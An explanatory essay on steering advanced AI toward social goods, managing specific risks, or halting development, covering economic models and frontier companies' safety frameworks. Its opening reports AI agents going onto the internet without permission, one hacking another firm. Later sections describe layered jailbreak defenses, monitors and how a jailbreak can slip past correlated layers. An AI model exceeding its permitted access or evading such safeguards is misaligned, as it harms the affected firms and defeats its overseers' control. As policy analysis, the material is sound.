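# Steering advanced AI toward social goods, managing specific risks, or halting development: the arguments and the evidence

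## Three answers to the question of what to do about advanced AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means general-purpose systems that write text and computer code, reason through problems and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without help. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models at any given time, which are called frontier models. Training and running them takes enormous computing power, or compute. Many of these companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is a further step, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

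Specialists had argued for years about whether to stop, slow or help the development of advanced AI. The argument became a national one in the United States in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts that both companies had recently disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone onto the internet without permission, in one case to hack another firm.

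Three of the proposed answers are steering, targeted risk management and a halt. Steering means influencing what people build and use AI for, so that more of it serves goals such as health, education and lower inequality. Targeted risk management means naming specific dangers, testing for each, and requiring safeguards against it while development continues. A halt is any enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, whether temporary (a pause) or permanent (a ban).

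Suppose a company is about to train a frontier model that will be unusually good at biology. Someone who favours steering would try to direct the model toward socially useful work. For example, a foundation might pay for the compute on condition that the model is used to study diseases that attract little research money because the patients are poor. A risk manager would focus on the danger that knowledge useful for a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. Testers would measure how much the model helps a novice make one and compare the result with a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a stop. A model that exceeds the threshold might be available only to vetted laboratories. Under a halt, the company would not train the model. This would prevent the weapons risk, but the medicines would come later or not at all, and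 people they could have saved would die.

A company could steer a model toward social goods and also manage its specific risks. A halt rules out both for the models it covers, but proposed halts vary widely in which models they cover. A ban on superintelligence alone, for example, would not affect a narrow biology tool.

### Steering

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes the fullest recent moral case for steering, and it centers on who benefits from an invention. It compares obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London, developed the forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A Volvo engineer designed the seat belt in 1959, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000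 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that the opportunity to benefit is not enough. They give five grounds: human rights, the duty to do great good at small sacrifice to oneself, the unfairness of the luck of birth, the shared knowledge that every invention draws on, and injustice in the world's economic rules. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. They admit that no single ground is sufficient by itself. The argument from human rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. The argument from beneficence depends on what counts as a small sacrifice, and frontier models are very expensive to build. They reply that the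 sacrifice should be measured against the size of the gain. They also leave open how to bring the benefits about, so their argument helps determine which goals AI should serve but has little bearing on whether anyone can steer it toward them.

Some economists hold a version of this position that focuses on work. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that firms have too little incentive to develop AI that extends human judgement, and propose remedies that include investment in health care and education. The position also has appeal in countries that do not build frontier models. The chair of India's GTT Foundation wrote in the Financial Express that health care, schooling, farming and finance for underserved communities are a more immediate priority for India than the existential risk of frontier AI, but that strong safety measures should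 accompany this work.

All of this requires that AI can be steered. The economist Joshua Gans doubts it. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes up his objection that millions of business decisions shape what a technology does to jobs, and that a policy plan cannot foresee them. According to MIT Sloan, speakers on a panel with Acemoglu warned that design choices become much harder to change once a system is widely adopted. Together, these points pose a problem for steering, because the best time to steer is also when policymakers know least about the effects.

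The case for steering also depends on the worst dangers being either unlikely or handled by others. *Longtermists*, who treat the distant future as a key moral priority, often rank AI as this century's leading threat to human survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that if the arguments for that threat are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. Conversely, anyone who finds the arguments strong has less reason to put steering first.

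### Targeted risk management

AI companies already manage specific risks in some form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the methods into risk management by developers, technical safeguards and monitoring, and efforts to make society more resilient to shocks that AI might cause. Some developers also give outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, employee-like access.

People who favor managing specific risks can disagree sharply about which risks to manage. Researchers in AI ethics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want action on biased hiring and policing software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Others concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

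A good argument for this approach is that much of it is useful no matter who is right about superintelligence. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* comes from the "AI as Normal Technology" school, which expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay rejects the extinction warnings as sincere but wrong, yet it finds society badly underprepared for pandemics and cyberattacks, both of which AI can make worse. A 2019 report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. That record supports the case for resilience, but it also gives reason to doubt that governments will act on the next list of named dangers.

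This approach is enough only if someone anticipates each danger, the tests catch it in time, and the safeguards hold. It is poorly suited to gradual harms. The same essay gives the example of chatbots drawing readers away from news sites, a slow loss that never crosses a threshold on any particular day. Someone must also act on a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger the pause. Risk management and halting development overlap in such promises, because a threshold that would really stop development is a conditional halt.

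### Halts

Most supporters of a halt can point to a short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk. The statement, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Since the prohibition ends when both conditions hold, it is strictly a pause of unknown length. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a treaty with China, an immediate pause on AI development until scientists have set clear safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He announced a bill for the ban in September 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

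The argument for a halt starts from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If nobody knows how to align a system much more intelligent than its developers, a problem missed in testing may be impossible to correct. Companies that see the danger still have a reason to continue, because a rival will build the system if they don't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a supporting argument, calls this a collective action problem and cites Elon Musk as an example, since he has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. One company's restraint therefore achieves little, and the draft concludes that a halt must include all relevant companies and governments.

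That conclusion is also the position's main difficulty. *Against Coercion* (2026) grants that a freeze is the safest choice in the abstract, but only if it is permanent and universal, and notes that no pause followed the 2023 open letter that asked for six months. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe's (2026) collection of expert reactions to a global slowdown, Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would welcome an agreement but finds it hard to imagine at present. He says the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked because industry had a clear alternative and acting cost much less. AI looks more like climate change, where the Paris Agreement had neither advantage.

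Supporters of a halt must also believe that the danger outweighs the harm of delay, a judgment that depends a good deal on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, a long pause harms anyone now ill with a disease that AI might help cure. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist later. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a small reduction in its probability can justify a long wait.

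### Pacing, and development without special limits

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk voiced support for slower development or common safety rules. *Against Coercion* notes that leaders who make such proposals do not want a complete freeze and hold that control is difficult but possible.

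Part of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building more capable successors. If that work speeds up, safety researchers have less time between models. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team over a serious risk that current systems are not aligned well enough for recursive self-improvement, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. In the biology example, the company would still train its model, but later or in smaller steps.

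Pacing AI development, like halting it, requires competitors to coordinate. It also requires an agreed way to tell when safety work has caught up, which a flat prohibition does not need while it is in force.

People at the other end want to encourage development with no special limits. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* lists the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who want to go faster. President Trump called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. There are stronger arguments for this position. Faster AI could bring medical advances and higher living standards sooner. Andreessen argues that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they removed. Heavy rules also fall hardest on small companies, and the economist Tyler Cowen adds that slowing development would not necessarily make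 it safer. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who says he supports guardrails but wants companies to police safety themselves, warned that a moratorium would mean losing the race with China, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

The case for leaving AI to ordinary law and the market holds only if these catch AI's harms well enough, and if the catastrophic risks are small or regulation would not reduce them. Its supporters, like those of steering, care about AI's benefits, but they trust the market to find them.

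### The "false binary" of present and future harms

Critics of AI once seemed divided over whether the harms that matter are those happening now or those that may come. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter, researchers who worked on AI's social risks objected that it put speculation ahead of damage the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call this picture of two camps a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary*, first posted in December 2023.

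Bristow and colleagues argue that the stereotypes of the "ethics" and "alignment" groups are inaccurate. In these stereotypes, the ethics group cares about bias and inequality, sees the causes as social and thinks the excitement about AI is hype. The alignment group cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and takes its motives from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available. But both groups distrust the companies and support many of the same policies, and many people fit neither, including security professionals and open-source developers. The labels "short term" and "long term" are also inaccurate, because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and loss of control might do serious damage within a decade.

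Alignment and ethics researchers disagree most deeply about probability. Alignment researchers expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Their disagreements over money and urgency follow from this. They also have different values, with alignment researchers prioritizing the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers prioritizing those who bear the heaviest burdens today. Surprisingly, ethics researchers believe developers can do something about the problems they study, even though they consider those problems social and therefore harder to fix, while alignment researchers consider their problems technical but doubt that developers can solve them.

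Not everyone wanted the reconciliation. The linguist Emily Bender objected to the word "schism" in a 2023 essay, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), arguing that the two groups had never been one. Some ethics researchers also wanted people who warn of extinction to admit that such warnings help AI companies by advertising the power of their products and inviting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In 2026 accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, were making much the same charge.

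Researchers are still divided this way, and the two fields, AI ethics and AI safety, mostly ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers from the two fields engaged with the other field, with 272 of the scores checked by hand. It classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 attacked the other field's framing, and 59 made a serious attempt to join the two. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. The 95.4 per cent figure overstates the divide, because a technical paper on noisy data has little reason to discuss discrimination. The collection also stops in July 2025, so it does not cover the following year.

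In politics, the division between the three answers has blurred. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate, includes all three. It calls for no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support, safety testing of chatbots before release, and AI that solves real problems and spreads its benefits broadly. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists unions and the consumer group Public Citizen among the signatories, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn of catastrophe. The institute's announcement, *Statement of shared principles on AI* (Hardin, 2026), opens with harm that AI has already done to children. People can sign a list of 33 principles because they care about three or four of them, so the coalition is weaker evidence of agreement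 than its breadth suggests, and some ethics advocates still call talk of extinction a distraction.

But the intrusions of 2026 have made loss of control partly a present harm, and the loudest disagreements that autumn were about speed and rival countries. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, spoke one after the other at a conference in Washington. Both demanded curbs on AI, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories.

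## The economic case for steering technology, and whether AI can be steered

The economic case for steering starts with how firms choose what to invent. They develop what they expect to sell at a profit, and drugs for a disease that mostly kills poor people have a small market, however many it kills. *Transforming Corporate Governance to Improve Access to Medicines in the Global South*, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking published in March 2026, argues that millions of people cannot afford medicines because drug companies organize their research around extracting value instead of public health. Firms also ignore much of what an invention does to wages. A company that replaces a clerk with software counts the salary as a saving but does not count the clerk's loss.

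None of this has to be a market failure in the economist's sense, because a competitive market can be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, and still leave many people very poor. The obvious remedy is to let firms choose the most productive technology and have the government redistribute the gains through taxes and transfers. Anyone who wants to steer the technology itself has to explain why redistribution isn't enough.

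### Korinek and Stiglitz's model

The most developed explanation is *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia. They ask when a society should accept a less productive technology because it is better for workers. In their model, people own different amounts of capital and different kinds of labor, and firms hire both. Output depends on these inputs and on a technology setting, A, which stands for choices such as how many tasks to automate. Firms choose the A that gives the most output, because that is the most profitable choice in a competitive market. Each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, so a change in A changes wages.

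Now suppose a planner wants to maximize everyone's well-being, perhaps giving some people extra weight. A planner who can move money between people at no cost makes the same choice as the market, and then redistributes. But if the planner cannot move money at all, technology is the only way to change anyone's income. It is then worth giving up some output to raise the incomes of the people who most need it. Firms will make the planner's choice if they face the following tax on the technology, which Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) write in this form (with slightly different symbols):

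τ = − Σₕ (∂wₕ/∂A) × Cov(u′ᵢ, ℓᵢₕ)

The sum runs over the inputs h, such as capital and unskilled labor. The first term, ∂wₕ/∂A, is how much the pay of input h changes as firms use more of the technology. In the second term, ℓᵢₕ is how much of input h person i owns, and u′ᵢ is how much one more dollar is worth to that person, including any extra weight from the planner. The covariance is positive if the owners of an input tend to be people who badly need the money. That is usually true of low-paid labor, so the tax is negative (a subsidy) for a technology that raises low wages and positive for one that lowers them.

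In a hypothetical economy, half the people are workers who earn $20,000 a year and half are owners who earn $100,000. One possible innovation is an assistant that raises everyone's income by $1,000. Another replaces some of the work, which raises each owner's income by $3,000 and lowers each worker's by $1,000. Both add $2,000 of output for each worker-owner pair, so market incentives don't favor either. Under a common assumption about utility, an extra dollar is worth five times as much to a worker as to an owner, because the worker has a fifth of the income. If gains and losses are weighted this way, the assistant produces a gain of 5 × $1,000 + $1,000 = $6,000 per pair, while the replacement produces a loss of 5 × $1,000 − $3,000 = $2,000.

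A government could still choose the replacement and move $2,000 from each owner to each worker. Everyone would then have the same income as with the assistant. But if a quarter of the money is lost to administration, tax avoidance and weaker incentives to earn, each owner must pay about $2,667 for a worker to receive $2,000. The assistant is then the cheaper way to give workers that amount, even if it raises output by up to $667 less than the replacement does. Steering is therefore worth more where safety nets are weak. Many poor countries have weak safety nets and do not build frontier models, so the governments with the most reason to steer AI often cannot.

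Korinek lists four properties that decide whether an innovation is good for workers in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*:

- whether it makes workers more productive or replaces them
- how much of the value it creates goes to labor
- how large the market is, and how much demand grows when the price falls
- how well off the affected workers already are

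The 2021 draft of the paper, by Korinek and Stiglitz, also covers whether poor people buy the product, a property that matters more for global poverty. A cheaper medicine can raise their real income without changing anyone's wage.

These properties can conflict. Software that lets each driver make twice as many trips makes drivers more productive, but a city needs fewer of them if demand hardly grows. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this happened with ride-hailing. They also note that an AI assistant, one of their examples of labor-friendly technology, can make workers dependent on it and less skilled.

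Automating slightly less than the market would choose can leave output almost unchanged, because output varies little near its peak. In one version of the model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and owners' share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. If output is highest with 40 per cent of tasks automated, stopping at 30 per cent lowers it by about 2 per cent. Workers' total income rises by about 14 per cent and owners' income falls by about 27 per cent. These figures come from putting numbers into the model's equation and are not estimates for any real economy, but they show why owners would fight such a policy.

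The argument so far treats the market as efficient, with inequality as its only problem. Two extensions in the 2021 draft give stronger grounds for steering. First, if workers have bargaining power because their skills are hard to replace, firms will choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even if that technology is less productive. Second, firms tend to undervalue the meaning, status and company that people get from work, because wages do not fully reflect these benefits.

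### When redistribution is the better policy

Other economists think taxes and transfers can address most of the inequality that automation causes. *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), finds that a robot tax combined with a more progressive version of the existing income tax would reduce inequality, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. A better-designed income tax would reduce it with a smaller loss. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whom AI replaces and workers whom it helps. The first group loses in absolute terms, but total output grows by enough for transfers to leave both groups better off. In that model people work the same amount however much the government taxes them, so redistribution causes no loss of efficiency. Korinek and Stiglitz drop this assumption. The gains from AI may well be large enough to compensate the workers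 who lose, but a government might not do so.

The cost of redistribution also affects political support for technological progress. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, a related paper, points out that everyone can support progress if compensating the losers is cheap enough. If it is too expensive, the losers may never be compensated, and they have good reason to resist.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that steering becomes more useful as machines begin to make labor less valuable, but less useful beyond a critical threshold. At first, workers become poorer and need larger transfers, and each extra dollar of redistribution costs more, which strengthens the case for steering. But steering toward better jobs works by making human labor more productive, and if machines can do nearly everything more cheaply, there is hardly any wage left to raise. The best policy then shifts toward redistribution.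 The threshold is a theoretical result with no predicted date.

The steering that remains past that point has a different purpose. Once people have a decent income from another source, such as a universal basic income, an extra dollar matters less to them and the other effects of technology matter more, so progress should aim directly at well-being. Korinek wants governments to encourage labor-friendly AI now while setting up a small universal income that grows automatically with the share of the economy that doesn't come from work. The case for steering toward health depends less on the threshold, since a cure helps a sick person whether or not anyone still has a job.

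### Acemoglu's argument that AI is on a harmful path

The model shows when a market might choose badly. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, argues that the market is choosing badly now. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026), he blames forty years of digital technology for greater inequality and a polarized labor market, and wants to redirect AI away from excessive automation.

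Daron Acemoglu told Tyler Cowen in July that automation frees people from back-breaking and routine work (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Conversations with Tyler, 2026). He is concerned about the balance between automation, which moves tasks from people to machines, and the creation of new tasks that need people. The handloom weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain lost two-thirds of their earnings. Wages recovered later in the century, when railways, new industries and offices needed workers with new skills. He estimates that new tasks account for 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans do now. But after 1980, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, much of the new work required a degree, while automation mostly displaced clerks and factory workers. Labor's share of the value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent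 in 2016.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides anyone with a screwdriver through a repair, so airlines can stop paying for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third prepares mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Only the third is clearly good for workers, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that tools like it may be rare.

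Firms may neglect tools that would make their staff more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that some managers automate instead to weaken a union, or to capture the high pay of workers they cannot easily replace, even if productivity falls. Developers then build what those managers want to buy. The field's fixation on AGI, which would make human expertise unnecessary, also steers developers toward automation.

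Acemoglu also doubts that automation will raise productivity enough to make up for the damage. He told Fortune (2026) that it raises productivity only if machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people, and that the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out a small gain. He told Fortune in February that wealth taxes may be necessary, but that "it’s not enough to tax the rich," and that American democracy would not survive more job destruction and inequality.

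The weakest part of the argument is the claim about where AI is heading now. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. Cowen objected to Acemoglu that American wages are high, that new tasks often come from the same machines that automate old ones, and that labor's share of national income has fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent if pay in company shares is counted. Acemoglu replied that automation and new tasks can advance at different speeds, and that firms have some choice over both. When Japanese and South Korean carmakers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs to create new tasks, while American companies did not. This is some of the better evidence that technology can be steered at all, because similar machines led to different jobs.

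The economic case for steering also depends on AGI being far off, which Acemoglu and colleagues believe but admit they cannot prove. If machines can learn each new task as quickly as people do, creating new tasks will not protect wages, and the economy will be past Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold.

### How governments and donors could steer

A developer invests in a project if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. Steering can lower a useful project's cost, raise its revenue, or make the alternatives less profitable.

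Research grants let a laboratory work on a problem that no customer would pay to solve. Public compute does the same for a university team that cannot outbid companies for chips, and the government can attach conditions to its use. The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is enough to make a difference, although industry now hires close to 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs. Philanthropies can also fund research without waiting for legislation. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in 2025 to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so when the company grows, the foundation has more money to steer AI with and a greater interest in the company's growth.

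A funder who pays in advance must guess which project will work. Prizes and purchase commitments avoid this problem by paying for results. A health ministry might promise to buy, at a fixed price, a million uses of a diagnostic tool that works offline in rural clinics and meets a set standard of accuracy. This creates a market for serving patients who could never have paid themselves. But a developer that fails loses its investment, so small firms may also need a grant to compete. Acemoglu and colleagues would like competitions modeled on those of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, but doubt that the failure of many publicly funded firms would be politically acceptable in the United States.

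Governments have more influence as customers than as funders of research. American public insurance programs spent $2.1 trillion on health care in 2023, about 700 times the annual federal budget for AI research. Acemoglu and colleagues propose using that spending to set goals for AI, for instance by paying for care that a nurse practitioner provides with AI support. After a 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, the share using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. Public money can therefore change what hospitals buy, but it is harder to get someone to invent a better product.

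Taxes change the relative cost of labor and machines. American tax law puts a much heavier burden on hiring workers than on buying software to replace them, and Acemoglu and colleagues would equalize the two burdens. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model of a robot tax, if a robot can do everything a worker can, the wage falls to the cost of the robot, and a tax on robots raises the wage by the amount of the tax. The tax authority would have to decide which software counts as a robot, which is hard when the same program helps one employee and replaces another. A tax on automation also does nothing to draw investment to neglected diseases, for which purchase commitments are much better suited.

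### Predicting what a technology will do

Gans also thinks the goal is confused. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people can lower its value. Acemoglu and colleagues call such tools a mixed blessing for workers. Gans replies that education does the same thing, and nobody calls universal schooling anti-worker. He also objects that many of their proposed policies do not correct any identifiable market failure.

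Some of the evidence that it is hard to predict how a technology will be used comes from Acemoglu and colleagues themselves, and it weakens their case. They praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work and criticize the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers, but they suspect that the technology is much the same. They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the first tool like the second.

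Gans's objection about market failure is less damaging to Korinek and Stiglitz, whose basic argument requires only that redistribution be costly. They acknowledge that a technology's effects are hard to predict, but reply that inventors may foresee effects that officials can't. They add that a government could announce its policy in advance and apply it only once the effects are clear, which would give developers a reason to avoid harmful designs. Developers would have to believe that a later government will keep the promise, even though businesses may depend on the technology by then.

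Paying for results addresses more of the problem, because the buyer has to define success but doesn't have to predict which design will achieve it. Defining success is much easier for some goals than for others. Trials can measure whether a vaccine prevents disease or whether pupils learn more, but economists still disagree about what makes a technology good for workers. The case for steering toward health and education is therefore stronger than the case for steering toward better jobs.

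### Aiming a general-purpose model

A frontier model is designed for many uses. A hospital can use it to summarize records while an employer uses it to screen applicants, and the developer may never learn what most customers do with it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) give an example in which society divides its scientists between raising general efficiency and automating jobs. In it, moving scientists toward automation lowers wages if machines are good enough substitutes for workers. That division hardly exists for general-purpose models, because research that makes a model better at helping an accountant will often make it better at replacing one.

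Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker AI is a different way to use AI, not a separate technology, but they argue that later decisions about products still matter a great deal. For example, developers at a Chinese delivery platform noticed that existing speech software could help couriers with hearing impairments. In 2024, they added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech, so that these couriers could talk to customers by phone. The couriers had been getting worse reviews than their colleagues, and the gap closed.

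Steering of this kind is clearly possible, but it doesn't change the underlying models. A ministry can pay for a tutoring product built on a frontier model without having any influence over what the next model can do. If the next model can replace the workers the current product helps, employers are free to switch to it.

### Tool AI

Using AI for good purposes also does not remove its dangers. A company that gives half its compute to medicine can still use the other half to train a system nobody can control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responds to this problem by combining steering with a ban. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes that companies develop "Tool AI" but not AGI or superintelligence.

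Aguirre's definition uses three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. The safest systems have only one. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but not general or especially capable, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is extremely capable but only at that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need careful management. Aguirre would forbid systems that fully combine all three, and limit computing power to help enforce the ban. People would make the important decisions about what a tool does. Where it acts alone, its developer would have to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. He hopes that mathematical proofs will one day guarantee properties such as a working off switch, but so far they work only for fairly short programs.

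Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" under this plan, because biologists with powerful tools could speed up medicine without AGI. He admits that some cures would take longer and that this is a real loss. But he argues that humanity can build AGI later if it becomes safe, and almost everyone will still benefit, while a catastrophe could not be undone. That argument is weaker on the person-affecting view, since those who die waiting never benefit.

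The plan answers the objection that steering ignores the worst dangers. It also helps with the previous objection, because a ban limits what the underlying models can become. It could also delay the economy from reaching Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold, so that human work keeps its value for longer. Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years and thinks some form of basic income will probably be necessary.

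The line between banned and permitted AI would be hard to draw. Companies already sell general and capable models as agents that work for long periods with little supervision, so a strict ban might take existing products off the market, while a loose one would permit much of what Aguirre fears. Like any halt, a ban would also have to bind rival companies and countries. Aguirre expects even the permitted tools to help criminals acquire chemical weapons, impersonate people at scale and manipulate users, unless governments restrict what developers can release and hold them liable for harm. Asked whether people can manage tools this powerful, he answers "a clear...maybe."

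## Company frameworks and laws aimed at specific risks

Even the tools that Aguirre would permit need checking for dangers such as help with chemical weapons. Companies already check their frontier models for such dangers, mostly under voluntary documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading companies followed.

The frameworks use different terms for much the same procedure. A company describes a way its model could cause severe harm, sets a capability threshold for that harm and tests the model. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards and decides whether they are strong enough for release. After release, it watches for misuse and reports what it finds.

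### The steps for biological weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as COVID-19's. A model crosses it if a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds of these specialists.

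Anthropic then has to find out whether a model has crossed either line, but it does not commit to particular tests in advance. In one common test, novices complete a planning task, half of them with access to the model, and experts score the plans. Growing a pathogen also takes laboratory skill that a written plan can't show, so the company has to judge from indirect evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. It was the first model to trigger the company's stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

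An attacker could ask the model for help or steal it. Against the first, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of defense, which it planned in 2024:

- access controls, which let vetted users such as vaccine researchers work with looser filters
- classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and can block them
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model
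- a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards

Suppose the classifiers miss one dangerous exchange in 100, and the slower monitoring misses one in ten. If the errors are unrelated, one in 1,000 gets through. But a good jailbreak may get past both layers for the same reason, and then the second layer adds much less. Anthropic therefore pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. It also built an automated system to search for them, aiming to find at least as much as those outsiders could collectively. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October.

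Someone who stole a model could run it without any of the four layers. The 2024 plans for preventing theft included requiring several people to approve any access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 report disclosed that for eleven months the classifiers had not covered some of the work that contractors did with the models, about 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, writes in *Anthropic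 Risk Report* that he had doubted these reports would be worth much, but changed his mind because this one revealed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry at the lower threshold, but its promises are weaker at the higher one. It recommends that every developer whose model can help design new weapons have security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such weapons.

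### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each danger it tracks. In biology, "High" means giving novices real help in making known threats, and "Critical" includes enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. These are close to Anthropic's two thresholds, but the consequences differ. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are, which amounts to a conditional pause. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it adds little to the overall risk.

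Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that reaches one of the company's "Critical Capability Levels" needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must approve the safety case before general release. For models that could speed up AI research, the same requirement applies to large-scale internal use. All three companies make release depend on an internal judgment about safeguards, and OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for stopping development.

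### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a rule like that. It wrote in its 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced tests specified in advance with a more general duty to show that a model was far enough below each threshold.

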